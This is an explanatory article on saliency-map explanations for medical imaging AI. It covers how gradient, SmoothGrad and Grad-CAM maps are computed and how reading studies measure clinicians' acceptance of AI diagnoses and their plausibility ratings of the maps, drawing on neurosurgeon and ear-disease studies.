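# Clinicians' acceptance of AI diagnoses and their ratings of saliency-map explanations

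## What saliency maps show and why doctors are asked to rate them

A saliency map, also called a heatmap or colour map, is a coloured overlay on an image that marks the regions with the most influence on a computer model's prediction. A radiologist might see one as a warm-coloured patch on a chest scan, displayed next to an AI program's diagnosis. Researchers who test these programs on doctors often ask whether the doctor accepts the diagnosis and how well the coloured regions fit the doctor's clinical judgment. Ratings of the map tend to be higher when the doctor accepts the diagnosis.

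The program behind the map is an image classifier, usually a convolutional neural network, which passes an image through many layers of small filters tuned on labelled examples. For an image $x$ it computes a score $S_c(x)$ for every diagnosis $c$ on a fixed list $C$, and outputs the diagnosis with the highest score:

$$\text{class}(x) = \operatorname{argmax}_{c \in C} S_c(x)$$

For a chest X-ray, the list might include pneumonia, heart failure and "no finding". The output doesn't include reasons. *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging* (Durak, Akinci D'Antonoli and colleagues, 2026), a review for radiologists, compares it to a pathology report that contains only "malignant, confidence 94%".

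An accurate model can still rely on the wrong features of an image. The same review describes pneumonia models that relied on traces of portable X-ray machines, and models for pneumothorax (a collapsed lung) that relied on the chest drain doctors insert to treat it. A model that detects the drain will miss patients who have not yet been treated, who most need the diagnosis.

If the map's colour sits on the drain, a radiologist could see that something is wrong and disregard the prediction. Jin, Li and Hamarneh (2022), in *Evaluating Explainable AI on a Multi-Modal Medical Imaging Task*, say that one of the main purposes of an explanation is to let doctors verify the model's decisions and spot its errors by judging how plausible the explanation is. Lago, Zamzmi and colleagues (2025) at the US Food and Drug Administration, in *Evaluating Explainability*, also expect explanations to let doctors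 compare the reasoning behind an output with their own.

The hope has some support from outside medicine. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, trained a network to tell photographs of doctors from photographs of nurses, and their maps highlighted faces and hairstyles. In the training pictures, 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. The team added female doctors and male nurses and retrained the network, and test accuracy rose from 82% to 90%. But these developers were looking for a flaw across many images and knew the right answers, while a doctor with one patient has neither many images to compare nor the right answer.

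### How the maps are made

The plain gradient measures how far the score moves when one pixel changes slightly. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, start from an easy case. Suppose the score were just a weighted sum of the pixels,

$$S_c(x) = \sum_{i,j} w_{ij}\,x_{ij} + b$$

where $x_{ij}$ is the brightness of the pixel in row $i$ and column $j$, $w_{ij}$ is that pixel's weight for diagnosis $c$, and $b$ is a constant. The size of $w_{ij}$ would then be the pixel's importance. A deep network is nothing like a weighted sum overall, but very close to any one image it behaves roughly like one, as a curve looks straight under magnification. The weights of that local approximation are the derivatives of the score, so the map is

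$$M_c(x)_{ij} = \left|\frac{\partial S_c(x)}{\partial x_{ij}}\right|$$

The absolute-value bars keep the size of the derivative and drop its sign. If the derivative at a pixel is 0.5, brightening that pixel by 0.01 raises the score by about 0.005. One backward pass through the network gives the derivatives for every pixel. A grey X-ray has one derivative per pixel. A colour image has one per colour channel at each pixel, and Simonyan and colleagues keep the one with the largest absolute value.

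A saliency map describes the model's behavior only for images very close to the one being explained. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, warns that changing a single pixel may produce a very different map. The map can also miss the cause of a diagnosis because of saturation. A large opacity in the lung may already have pushed the score so high that small changes to the pixels barely affect it, and the map then stays dark over the opacity even though it produced the diagnosis.

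Plain gradient maps also look speckled. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, suspected that the derivatives jump about at very small scales. They shifted an image by an amount of noise too faint for a person to notice and watched the derivatives at one pixel swing widely, while the network went on classifying the image correctly. Their remedy, SmoothGrad, is to make several copies of the image, add random noise to each, compute a gradient map for every copy and average the maps:

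$$\hat{M}_c(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} M_c(x + \varepsilon_k), \qquad \varepsilon_k \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I)$$

Here $n$ is the number of copies and $\varepsilon_k$ is the noise added to copy $k$. The expression on the right means that each pixel's noise comes independently from a bell curve with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$ ($I$ is the identity matrix). Smilkov and colleagues got good results with $\sigma$ at 10% to 20% of the gap between the darkest and brightest pixel values, and saw little improvement beyond 50 copies. According to *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), averaging makes the map slightly less precise about the exact image, because the average describes the image's neighbourhood. The same averaging also works with other gradient methods.

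Smilkov and colleagues chose their smoothing settings by eye because they had no correct map to measure against. They also conceded that the speckle might be real, marking scattered pixels that the network did depend on. A smoother map is easier to look at but may not be more accurate. Colour scaling raises the same concern. A few pixels usually have derivatives far above the rest, and the map can come out almost black unless the software caps them (Smilkov and colleagues suggest the 99th percentile). Researchers planning a rating study should fix such settings beforehand, since they change the picture that doctors rate.

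Grad-CAM works further inside the network. Each filter in a convolutional layer produces a feature map, a small grid of numbers recording how strongly the filter responded at each place in the image. Selvaraju and colleagues use the last convolutional layer, where filters respond to fairly complex things such as parts of objects and the grid still preserves position. Call the $k$-th feature map $A^k$, its value in row $i$ and column $j$ $A^k_{ij}$, and the number of cells in the grid $Z$. The first step gives each feature map a weight for diagnosis $c$, the average effect of its cells on the score:

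$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_i \sum_j \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}$$

The second step adds up the feature maps with those weights and discards whatever comes out negative:

$$L^c = \text{ReLU}\left(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\right)$$

$L^c$ is the finished map, and ReLU keeps positive numbers and changes negative ones to zero. If two feature maps have weights 0.5 and −0.2, a cell where their values are 4 and 1 has a weighted sum of 1.8 and is highlighted. A cell with values 0 and 3 has a sum of −0.6, which ReLU changes to zero, so it is not highlighted. Selvaraju and colleagues wanted only the regions that favour the diagnosis, and found that without ReLU the map sometimes highlighted other objects too.

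The resulting map is coarse. In the networks used, the grid was 14 by 14 cells, so on an image 224 pixels wide each cell covers a block of 16 by 16 pixels. Software stretches the grid to fit the image, which gives the familiar red blob its soft, rounded edges, so those edges do not trace anatomy.

### What a map leaves out

Each method yields only one number per location. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, objects that knowing which part of an image a network uses does not tell the user how the network uses it. Rudin gives the example of a photograph of a dog, where the map of the evidence for a Siberian husky looks essentially the same as the map of the evidence for a transverse flute.

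Selvaraju and colleagues had also noticed that pixel-level gradient maps look much the same for different classes. Grad-CAM separates the classes better, so in a picture of a cat and a dog, the map for "cat" covers the cat and the map for "dog" covers the dog. This answers only half of the objection, because the map still doesn't show which feature in the region the network used. A patch over the lower right lung fits a network that responded to haze in the air spaces, but it fits equally well one that responded to the edge of a rib or to a tube lying across the same spot. *Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods* (Galinkin, 2022) repeats this point for medical images. Doctors have to infer the feature themselves, and will most naturally assume it is the one a doctor would have used.

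These maps also don't show which evidence counts against the diagnosis. Plain gradient maps use absolute values, which hide whether brightening a pixel would raise or lower the score, and Grad-CAM's ReLU removes regions with negative values.

### Plausibility and faithfulness

Plausibility is how well the highlighted regions fit clinical judgment, and a plausibility rating is a clinician's score for that fit. Jin and colleagues asked neurosurgeons "how closely the highlighted areas of the heatmap match with your clinical judgment?" Lago and colleagues consider a pneumonia map plausible if it marks the parts of the lung where a radiologist would expect signs of pneumonia. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model computed, regardless of what a clinician thinks of it.

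Papers use different terms for these properties. Lago and colleagues call faithfulness "fidelity". *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (Innani, You and colleagues, 2026) uses "causal validity" for whether altering a region changes the prediction, and "causability" for whether the explanation helps an expert and agrees with established knowledge.

A small invented classifier shows how the two come apart. Suppose it takes only two quantities from an X-ray: $h$, the haziness of the lower right lung on a scale from 0 to 1, and $m$, which is 1 if the film has a portable-scanner label in the corner and 0 if it does not. Patients too ill to leave their beds get portable scans, so the label goes along with pneumonia fairly often, and training has settled on the score

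$$S = 0 \cdot h + 4 \cdot m$$

A film with $h = 0.8$ and $m = 1$ scores 4. Erasing the label lowers the score to 0, but clearing the haze leaves it at 4.

A map that colours the corner label is faithful, but any radiologist would call it implausible. A method that colours the haziest part of the lungs whatever the model computes would produce a plausible but unfaithful map. If training had produced $S = 4 \cdot h + 0 \cdot m$ instead, the same lung map would be faithful. A doctor cannot tell from the map which formula the model uses, which is why Durak and colleagues worry more about plausible, unfaithful maps than about the reverse. A doctor would also mark down the corner map, even though it exposes the model's fault.

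Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, conclude that human ratings cannot measure faithfulness, because anyone able to judge it would already understand the model and not need the explanation. They also want researchers to treat faithfulness as a matter of degree. Rudin's argument supports this, since a perfectly faithful explanation would duplicate the model. Testing faithfulness requires altering the image. Selvaraju and colleagues masked patches of photographs and compared the change in the model's score with the Grad-CAM map. The rank correlation was 0.254, where 1 would be a perfect match.

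Doctors are needed to assess plausibility. Jin and colleagues reviewed 102 papers that applied or proposed explanation methods for medical images and found that only 8% had physicians do this.

### One reading of a chest X-ray

A radiologist might look at the chest X-ray of a breathless patient and write down "heart failure" before seeing any AI output. The program then displays "pneumonia", with a patch of colour over the lower right lung. She looks again and changes her diagnosis to pneumonia. This is acceptance, because her diagnosis first differed from the model's prediction and she then adopted that prediction. It would have been initial agreement if she had written "pneumonia" before seeing the prediction. Final agreement means that her last diagnosis matches the prediction, whether she started with it or switched to it.

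| First diagnosis | AI prediction | Last diagnosis | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | Pneumonia | Pneumonia | Initial agreement and final agreement |
| Heart failure | Pneumonia | Pneumonia | Acceptance and final agreement |
| Heart failure | Pneumonia | Heart failure | No agreement at either point |
| Pneumonia | Pneumonia | Heart failure | Initial agreement only |

If the patient in fact has heart failure, adopting "pneumonia" is overreliance, which means following the model's advice when it is wrong.

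A trust rating is the radiologist's stated confidence in the AI system, say 3 out of 7, and it may not match what she does with the advice. She may think poorly of the program and still accept this prediction because a second look at the image convinced her. Some papers use "acceptance" to mean something closer to this general attitude. *Do explainable AI (XAI) methods improve the acceptance of AI* (Manz, Bäcker and colleagues, 2025), for example, uses it to mean users' willingness to have AI in clinical practice. A gain in "acceptance" in one paper may therefore not be comparable to a gain in another.

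### The map or the diagnosis?

The radiologist then rates the map. If she now accepts that the patient has pneumonia, she scores the map high because it highlights the hazy lower right lung, where she would have pointed herself. If she still thinks the patient has heart failure, she expects an enlarged heart and fluid at the base of both lungs, so a patch on one side seems a poor explanation of the film. Because the map is identical in both cases, a doctor's plausibility rating may reflect her view of the diagnosis rather than of the map.

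Part of the link between ratings and agreement may come from how plausibility is defined. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) defines a plausible explanation as one that convinces people of the model's prediction, whether or not the prediction is correct or the explanation is faithful. Under that definition, we would expect ratings and agreement to rise and fall together. The question the neurosurgeons answered is narrower, but "your clinical judgment" presumably includes the diagnosis they have just made.

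*Sensible AI* (2022), which draws on the psychology of how people make sense of events, describes how a saliency map could mislead a radiologist. The radiologist sees a COVID-19 prediction with a map marking areas inside the lungs. Because the lungs are a reasonable place for COVID-19 to be, the radiologist may look no further, even though the model is relying on spurious correlations.

Doctors may merely approve of maps attached to diagnoses they share, but other causes would produce the same correlation between ratings and agreement. A good map might show a doctor a finding she had missed, and so lead her to accept the diagnosis. Or the disease may be so obvious on the film that the doctor and the model each find it independently, and the map highlights it.

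People can respond to differences between saliency maps even when the predictions are the same. Selvaraju and colleagues showed 54 online workers pairs of maps from two networks, one more accurate than the other, using only images that both networks had classified correctly. On a scale from −2 to 2, where positive numbers favoured the more accurate network, the workers' average rating was 1.27 for maps made with the version of Grad-CAM that adds fine detail. However, the workers were looking at everyday photographs, saw only correct predictions, and had not already committed to a diagnosis.

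## How to measure acceptance and plausibility in a reading study

In a reading study, doctors diagnose a fixed set of images, usually with and without help from an AI system. To measure acceptance, researchers need at least two diagnoses from each doctor for each image, one before seeing the AI output and one after. To measure plausibility, they need doctors to rate the saliency map. The order in which doctors see the image, the prediction and the map affects what both measurements mean.

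### Committing to a diagnosis first

Researchers can distinguish acceptance of an AI prediction from initial agreement only if they record the doctor's diagnosis before showing the prediction. If a prediction of pneumonia is on the screen from the start, a doctor who diagnoses pneumonia may have accepted the prediction or may have reached the same diagnosis without it.

Writing down a first diagnosis may also change what the doctor does next. Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, gave 19 veterinary radiologists X-rays of 40 dogs and asked them to mark each of 33 findings as present or absent. Eleven of the radiologists saw the AI's output together with the image, and eight saw it only after entering provisional answers. Final answers matched the AI's on 91% of findings in the first group and 89% in the second. The second group changed only 70 of its 10,560 provisional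 answers, equal to about 5% of the answers on which it had first disagreed with the AI. It also rated the AI less useful than the first group did.

By contrast, *Designing AI-Based Work Processes* reports that, among physicians who thought aloud as they worked, those who received AI advice after making a diagnosis were the most accurate. They were also better at telling right advice from wrong than those who had it from the start. Committing to a diagnosis first may therefore make doctors stubborn in one setting and careful in another. Either way, an acceptance rate from a study in which doctors commit first may not apply in a clinic where the prediction appears with the image.

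Researchers who don't record clinicians' diagnoses before showing them the AI's output can still estimate its influence on a group. Fogliato and colleagues' software flagged a finding in red when the AI's confidence was at least 60%. Findings just below and just above that threshold should look about equally suspicious, so a jump in how often radiologists report them would suggest that the flag influenced them. The estimated jump was 24 percentage points among radiologists who saw the flags from the start and 11 points among those who recorded a diagnosis before seeing them. The second group changed so few answers that the flags can hardly explain most of its jump, so the 13-point difference is probably a better estimate of the flags' effect than the full 24 points. This method can't show which radiologist changed her mind about which dog, so researchers can't use it to link acceptance to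 the rating of a particular map.

### Whether the prediction or the map comes next

In *Evaluating the Clinical Utility of Artificial Intelligence Assistance and its Explanation*, Jin, Fatehi and colleagues showed 35 neurosurgeons the AI's output in stages. For each MRI scan, the surgeons graded a brain tumour, saw the AI's grade and answered again, then saw the saliency map, gave a final grade and rated the map. Collecting three grades per scan let the researchers separate changes that followed the prediction from changes that followed the map, and most followed the prediction. The drawback is that surgeons rate the map after they have already accepted or rejected the prediction it is meant to explain.

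In *Reporting radiographers' interaction with Artificial Intelligence*, Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2024) showed participants the saliency map before the AI's verdict. Twelve British radiographers, all trained to write diagnostic reports, marked any abnormality on X-rays of arms, hands and shoulders. They then compared the map with their marks, and only afterwards saw the AI's verdict of "pathology" or "no pathology". This order prevented the verdict from influencing their judgment of the map, though they may have guessed it. But it also meant that they judged the map without knowing which verdict it explained. The software produced a map for every image, and the meaning of a bright patch on a wrist depends on whether the verdict is "pathology" or "no pathology".

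Showing the prediction and the saliency map together is closest to how a product would work, but it is the least informative about the map. In *From routine full-spine radiographs to decision-oriented Risser stratification* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), three spine surgeons judged skeletal maturity on 50 X-rays, first unaided and then, at least a week later, with the prediction and a Grad-CAM map on screen. In the second session, they read each case 10 to 12 seconds faster and agreed better with the expert reference. The map may have contributed nothing to these gains, and some of the improvement could be due to practice, since all three surgeons did the unaided session first.

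A comparison condition that shows only the AI's prediction lets a study isolate a saliency map's effect on accuracy. *Fool Me Once?* (Kayser, Menzat and colleagues, 2024) included one in a study of 85 doctors and medical students reading chest X-rays. Each participant read 20 cases with only the AI's suggestion, 20 with a saliency map added, 20 with a written explanation and 20 with both. But participants saw the suggestion before giving any diagnosis of their own, so the study can measure their final agreement with the AI but not their acceptance of its suggestions.

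Cabitza, Cameli and colleagues (2022), in *Painting the black box white*, tested whether readers rate an explanation differently if they make a diagnosis before seeing the AI's advice. They asked 44 cardiology residents and specialists to interpret 20 heart tracings (ECGs). About half wrote a diagnosis before seeing the advice, and the rest saw the advice at once. Both groups then read a short written explanation and rated it, and their ratings were practically identical. Committing to a diagnosis could still affect ratings, because both groups had seen the advice and recorded a diagnosis by the time they read the explanation. A better test would have some readers rate the explanation before they had taken any position. Readers may also rate saliency maps differently from written explanations.

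### What to ask about the map

The neurosurgeons rated how closely the map matched "your clinical judgment", from 0 ("Not close at all") to 10 ("Very close"). The radiographers reported whether the map agreed with all, more than half, less than half or none of the areas "I have previously identified", or they answered "No pathology". Both questions define a good map as one that agrees with the person rating it.

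The radiographers' and neurosurgeons' questions can produce different ratings for a map that highlights too much. If a radiographer marks one fracture on a wrist X-ray and the map colours the whole wrist, it gets the top answer because it covers every area she identified. A neurosurgeon could rate an equally indiscriminate map lower, because her question lets her consider what the map should have left out.

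Suppose the reader misses the fracture and the map highlights it. Under the neurosurgeons' question, she would rate the map poorly unless it changed her mind. Under the radiographers' question, she would answer "No pathology", and Rainey and colleagues excluded those answers from their analysis of agreement with the maps. A map that could have helped her find the fracture therefore gets a low score or none. The exclusion also removes cases in which the AI reported an abnormality and the reader saw none, which anyone studying how ratings relate to disagreement would want to keep.

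Researchers can instead ask readers whether the explanation suits the AI's diagnosis. Cabitza and colleagues called this rating "appropriateness" and told readers that it meant whether the explanation "had something to do with the given advice" and was plausible and correct with regard to that advice. In principle, a cardiologist who rejects the diagnosis can still rate its explanation highly.

The cardiologists didn't separate the questions much. Their ratings of appropriateness correlated with those of comprehensibility (0.86) and usefulness (0.82), so they may have been giving one overall opinion in all three ratings. The ratings also reflected quality only weakly. A cardiologist had written the 20 explanations and made eight of them wrong or partly irrelevant, but readers did not rate those eight significantly lower. Careful wording of the questions alone is therefore unlikely to keep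 a reader's opinion of the diagnosis out of the rating.

In *Producing radiologist-quality reports for interpretable artificial intelligence*, Gale, Carneiro and colleagues (2018) showed five doctors 30 X-rays of hip fractures with three kinds of explanation, and told them to assume that the diagnosis came from an unknown and untrusted source. The doctors scored each kind from 1 (completely unsatisfactory) to 10 (perfect). SmoothGrad maps averaged 4.4, generated sentences 7.0, and the two together 8.8. The scores show that this small group preferred sentences to maps, but not whether the maps marked the right part of the bone. Every X-ray showed a real fracture, so the scores also don't show how doctors would rate the explanation of a false alarm.

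Kayser and colleagues had three experienced radiologists who weren't among the 85 participants score each explanation's correctness from 1 to 7, and then averaged the three scores. Because the participants didn't give these scores, their agreement with the AI couldn't affect them. But the question each radiologist answered depended on her own opinion of the diagnosis. Radiologists who thought the AI was right rated how correctly the map explained its suggestion, while those who thought it was wrong rated how correctly the map highlighted findings that would be relevant to that suggestion. The second wording lets a map score well even when the diagnosis is wrong, though scores from two different questions are hard to compare, and explanations of wrong suggestions generally scored much lower.

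Participants in the same study answered a different question, about how useful the explanation was for deciding whether the AI was right. A map that helps a clinician spot the AI's mistake deserves a high usefulness score, even if it looks implausible. When participants correctly rejected the AI's suggestion, they rated less correct saliency maps as more useful. A usefulness score therefore can't replace a plausibility rating.

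Trust needs its own question, and the timing of that question matters. Jin and colleagues asked about trust three times in the survey, so their ratings describe trust in the system and can't be matched to individual maps. Rainey's team asked after every map and again after every verdict, which allows matching but can lead readers to treat trust as agreement with the AI's output on that case.

### When to take the final diagnosis

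Doctors have to give their final diagnosis after seeing the saliency map, or the map can't change it. It is less clear whether they should give it before or after rating the map. If the diagnosis comes first, a doctor who has just rejected the AI's prediction for a second time has a reason to rate the map lower, if only to be consistent. A doctor who rates the map first and gives it 9 out of 10 may feel some pressure to accept the AI's diagnosis. Researchers could assign half the doctors to each order and compare the results.

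A study should also ask doctors the same question before and after they see the AI's output. In *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection*, a 2026 survey, doctors first said whether they saw a collapsed lung on an X-ray. After seeing the AI's annotation, they said whether they would order a CT scan, choosing from answers such as "the AI made me drop the CT". The second question measures how doctors think the AI influenced them, but it doesn't provide a second diagnosis to compare with the first.

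### Why the denominator matters

Let $D_1$ be a doctor's first diagnosis of an image, $D_2$ the last one and $A$ the AI's prediction. Write $n(\cdot)$ for the number of readings that meet a condition and $N$ for the number of all readings. Then

$$\text{acceptance rate} = \frac{n(D_1 \neq A \text{ and } D_2 = A)}{n(D_1 \neq A)}$$

$$\text{final agreement rate} = \frac{n(D_2 = A)}{N}$$

The final agreement rate includes readings where the doctor already agreed with the AI and so had nothing to accept. If doctors and the AI initially agree on 90 of 100 images and no doctor changes an answer, final agreement is 90% but acceptance is zero.

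*Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy* (Yi, Chae and colleagues, 2026) reports the counts needed to compare the two. Thirteen clinicians each read 100 endoscope images of the ear, giving 1,300 readings. They classified each image as chronic otitis media (a visible hole in the eardrum), otitis media with effusion (fluid behind the eardrum) or neither. Three months later they read the images again with the AI's predictions.

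Clinicians' first diagnosis differed from the AI's in 499 readings. They then adopted the AI's diagnosis in 395 of these, an acceptance rate of 79.2%. In the other 104, they kept their own diagnosis 90 times and chose a third one 14 times.

| | Otology professors | Senior residents | Junior residents | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial agreement | 224 of 300 (74.7%) | 313 of 500 (62.6%) | 264 of 500 (52.8%) | 801 of 1,300 (61.6%) |
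| Acceptance | 50 of 76 (65.8%) | 157 of 187 (84.0%) | 188 of 236 (79.7%) | 395 of 499 (79.2%) |
| Final agreement | about 87% | about 92% | about 87% | about 89% |
| Final diagnosis right after accepting | 48 of 50 (96.0%) | 152 of 157 (96.8%) | 179 of 188 (95.2%) | 379 of 395 (95.9%) |
| Final diagnosis right after rejecting | 11 of 26 (42.3%) | 14 of 30 (46.7%) | 8 of 48 (16.7%) | 33 of 104 (31.7%) |

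The final agreement figures are calculated from the other counts. The professors, for example, ended with the right diagnosis in 269 readings. They had rejected the AI's diagnosis in 11 of those, so the other 258 matched it. They had also adopted a wrong diagnosis from the AI twice, which brings the total to about 260 out of 300. The totals could be off by at most two readings for the professors and eight for the junior residents.

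Professors and junior residents thus ended up agreeing with the AI about equally often, but the junior residents changed their minds more often. The professors mostly agreed with the AI from the start and accepted about two-thirds of the diagnoses they had disagreed with. The junior residents initially agreed only about half the time and accepted four-fifths of the rest. Someone who saw only the final agreement rates would think that the AI had influenced both groups equally.

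The contrast is larger with the veterinary radiologists. Those who committed to an answer first also finished at 89% agreement, but their acceptance rate was only about 5%. Most of the 33 findings were absent from most of the dogs, so the radiologists and the AI could agree on many answers without either influencing the other. *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography* reports overall agreement with the AI of 84.1% for consultants and 81.4% for junior residents. These figures are not acceptance rates either, because readers can agree with the AI without being influenced by it.

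A study can measure overreliance by comparing how often clinicians accept the AI's diagnosis in disagreements where the AI is right and in those where it is wrong. TheKO share of accepted diagnoses that were right is less informative. Here it was 95.9%, but the AI was right on 95 of the 100 images, so even indiscriminate acceptance would have given a high figure. Clinicians adopted a wrong AI diagnosis 16 times, and 33 times they rejected one and were right. The AI was therefore wrong in at least 49 of the disagreements, and clinicians accepted its diagnosis in at most a third of those. They accepted it at least 84% of the time when it was right, so they did distinguish right diagnoses from wrong ones, though far from perfectly.

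Yi and colleagues showed these clinicians only the predicted categories, with no confidence scores and no saliency maps or other explanations. The study therefore has no plausibility ratings, and its 79.2% acceptance rate is for predictions alone. Researchers who report a similar rate for an AI system with saliency maps would need to measure acceptance without the maps before attributing the rate to them.

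The three-month gap also complicates the measurement, because people change their minds without any help. In 33 readings, a clinician's first diagnosis was right and matched the AI's, but the second was wrong. The AI can't have caused those changes, and Yi and colleagues attribute them to ordinary variation in how the same person reads the same image. Some of the 395 acceptances must also be ordinary variation that happened to match the AI's answer. Such changes may be fairly common among the junior residents, who were right only 54.4% of the time at first and might well have answered differently on any second reading.

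Everyone also did the unaided session first, so learning between sessions could look like acceptance. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* describes a way to avoid this problem. Nine readers went through the same brain scans twice, at least four weeks apart, and each session mixed scans with and without AI marks, so any improvement between sessions helped both conditions about equally. Readers may still change their minds spontaneously, and counting those changes would require a second unaided reading. Taking both diagnoses in one sitting, as the neurosurgeon study did, leaves much less time for such changes, but the doctor then clearly remembers her first answer and may be inclined to defend it.

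## The neurosurgeon study of brain tumour grading

In a study published in 2024, Jin and colleagues asked 35 neurosurgeons in Canada to grade gliomas, tumours that grow from the brain's supporting cells, using MRI scans alone. Each tumour was either a glioblastoma (grade IV, the most aggressive) or a lower-grade glioma (grade II or III). The grade helps a surgeon decide whether to operate aggressively, take a biopsy or wait. Each surgeon gave all their answers about a scan in one sitting, so the study shows when surgeons changed their minds.

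### Surgeons, scans and model

The team contacted 236 eligible doctors. The 35 who took part were 12 attending (fully qualified) neurosurgeons, two fellows and 21 residents (still in training). Twenty-nine of them read all 25 scans, and six stopped after 2 to 17. Because the survey was anonymous, the team screened out guessers by keeping only people who graded more than 55% of scans correctly without help.

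The AI was a convolutional neural network trained on part of a public collection of 369 glioma scans. The grades in that collection came from examining tissue. The AI graded 90.5% of 74 test scans correctly. The researchers drew their 25 scans from those 74 and kept roughly the same proportion of correct predictions, with the AI right on 22 (88%). Surgeons saw the AI's test results before they began, so they knew it was usually right.

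Surgeons graded each tumour three times: alone, after seeing the AI's grade, and after seeing the saliency map, which they then rated from 0 to 10. Before the map appeared, they were asked whether they wanted to see it, but they saw it regardless of their answer. The 744 map ratings averaged 6.12.

They chose SmoothGrad from 16 ways of making maps because it did best on a test of faithfulness. The test deletes the parts of the scan that a map marks as most important, then the next most important, and tracks how fast the model's accuracy falls. If the map has found what the model relies on, accuracy falls quickly and the area under the accuracy curve (AUPC) is small. The score for a method $H$ compares this area with the area for a random order of deletion, $H_b$:

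$$\Delta\text{AUPC}(H) = \text{AUPC}(H_b) - \text{AUPC}(H)$$

The score can run from −1 to 1, and zero means no better than random. SmoothGrad scored 0.33, the highest of the 16.

SmoothGrad was the most faithful method by one measure, but it did much worse on another test of faithfulness, in a 2022 paper in which Jin and colleagues compared the same 16 methods. An MRI examination contains several kinds of image, called sequences, and the researchers trained a second network on artificial tumours so that it relied on only one of the four sequences. On average, only 3% of SmoothGrad's colour on that sequence fell inside the tumour, the second-lowest figure among the 16. When a neurosurgeon gave a SmoothGrad map a low rating, the map may therefore have explained the model poorly, as well as failing to match her own judgment.

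### Accuracy and acceptance

Surgeons' average accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% when they saw the AI's prediction (p = 0.002). It was 88.5% after they saw the saliency map, but this further increase was not statistically significant (p = 0.35). Surgeons with AI help did not do significantly better than the AI alone at either stage.

The averages somewhat overstate the AI's help. They give every surgeon equal weight, including those who read only a few scans, and two who left early went from 67% to 100%. For the 29 who finished, the averages calculated from the published figures are 82.2% alone, 85.8% with the prediction and 86.3% with the map.

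The team also counted how often surgeons and the AI were right or wrong together, over 759 readings:

| | Surgeon alone | After the prediction | After the map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 576 | 612 | 616 |
| AI right, surgeon wrong | 94 | 58 | 54 |
| AI wrong, surgeon right | 50 | 42 | 43 |
| Both wrong | 39 | 47 | 46 |

Surgeons initially disagreed with the AI in 144 readings. The AI was right in 94 of these and wrong in 50. After seeing its prediction, surgeons switched to the AI's grade in 44 readings, an acceptance rate of 31%. They accepted 36 of the 94 correct predictions (38%) and 8 of the 50 wrong ones (16%), which are cases of overreliance. No surgeon who had initially agreed with the AI changed their mind at this stage.

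Surgeons made only 13 further changes to their grades after seeing the map. According to the team's flow chart, they switched to a correct AI grade six times and to an incorrect one twice. They abandoned an incorrect grade that they had shared with the AI three times and a correct one twice. Nine changes were therefore for the better and four for the worse, a difference that could easily be due to chance. No comparison group looked at the scans a third time without a map, so some of the 13 changes might have happened anyway.

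Over both stages, acceptance was between 33% and 36%. The exact figure depends on the five surgeons' answers that moved away from the AI's after the map was shown, and whether they had matched the AI's from the start or only after the surgeons saw its prediction. In the ear study by Yi and colleagues, clinicians accepted 79% of the AI diagnoses they had disagreed with, but they gave their second answers three months after their first, whereas the neurosurgeons had graded the same tumour moments earlier.

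Residents and fellows together accepted 31 of the 65 correct predictions they had first disagreed with (48%), while attending surgeons accepted 5 of 29 (17%). The two groups were closer on wrong predictions, accepting 6 of 35 (17%) and 2 of 15 (13%) respectively. The junior doctors were more open to the AI's advice mainly when it was correct. The numbers are small, though, with only seven acceptances by attending surgeons.

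Five scans account for 109 of the 144 disagreements. All 50 disagreements with a wrong prediction came from two scans (171 and 212). The other 59 came from three scans (099, 063 and 277) on which the AI was right but more than half of the surgeons initially disagreed with it.

Surgeons accepted the AI's grade in 38% of disagreements when it was right and 16% when it was wrong, but this difference may partly reflect how difficult the scans were, rather than an ability to tell good advice from bad. On the three difficult scans where the AI was right, surgeons accepted its grade in 16 of 59 disagreements (27%), compared with 20 of 35 (57%) on the easier scans. Case 099 is the closest match for the two wrong predictions, since about four in five surgeons disagreed with the AI on each of the three scans. They accepted the right prediction in 5 of 25 disagreements and each of the wrong ones in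 4 of 25. When most surgeons thought a tumour was the other grade, they accepted the AI's prediction almost as often when it was wrong as when it was right.

### When surgeons asked for the map

Surgeons asked for the map more often when their first grade differed from the AI's. Jin and colleagues found this association across 746 answers (p < 0.001). On case 099, 77% wanted the map, compared with 17% on case 270, where everyone agreed with the AI.

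Surgeons also differed widely in how often they asked for a map. Five never asked, three asked every time, and about two-thirds asked for fewer than 30% of the maps. All five surgeons interviewed said that a map was most useful when they disagreed with the AI. One added that a map was less relevant if it only confirmed a diagnosis already made.

Surgeons who agree with the AI's diagnosis may glance at the saliency map and rate it highly, while those who disagree may examine it for faults. Ratings would then correlate with agreement even if no surgeon meant to judge the diagnosis. The survey didn't record how long surgeons spent on each map, so it can't show whether this happened.

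### How much ratings depend on the rater

Ratings varied more between surgeons than between maps. One surgeon gave the maps an average of 1.04, and another gave all 25 of them a 10. Among the 29 who finished the survey, the standard deviation of surgeons' average ratings works out to about 2.3 points, compared with about 1.1 for the average ratings of the 25 maps. Jin and colleagues also found little agreement between raters in the 2022 paper's survey of six neurosurgical trainees, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.16 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance).

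Surgeons with a more positive general attitude towards AI rated the maps higher. The 18 who called themselves interested in AI or excited about it each gave the maps an average rating of at least 5.68, while the six who were sceptical or not interested each averaged 5.25 or less. A low rating may therefore reflect the surgeon's view of AI more than the quality of a particular map. The maps could also have influenced the surgeons' attitudes, because the survey asked about attitudes after the surgeons had seen 25 maps.

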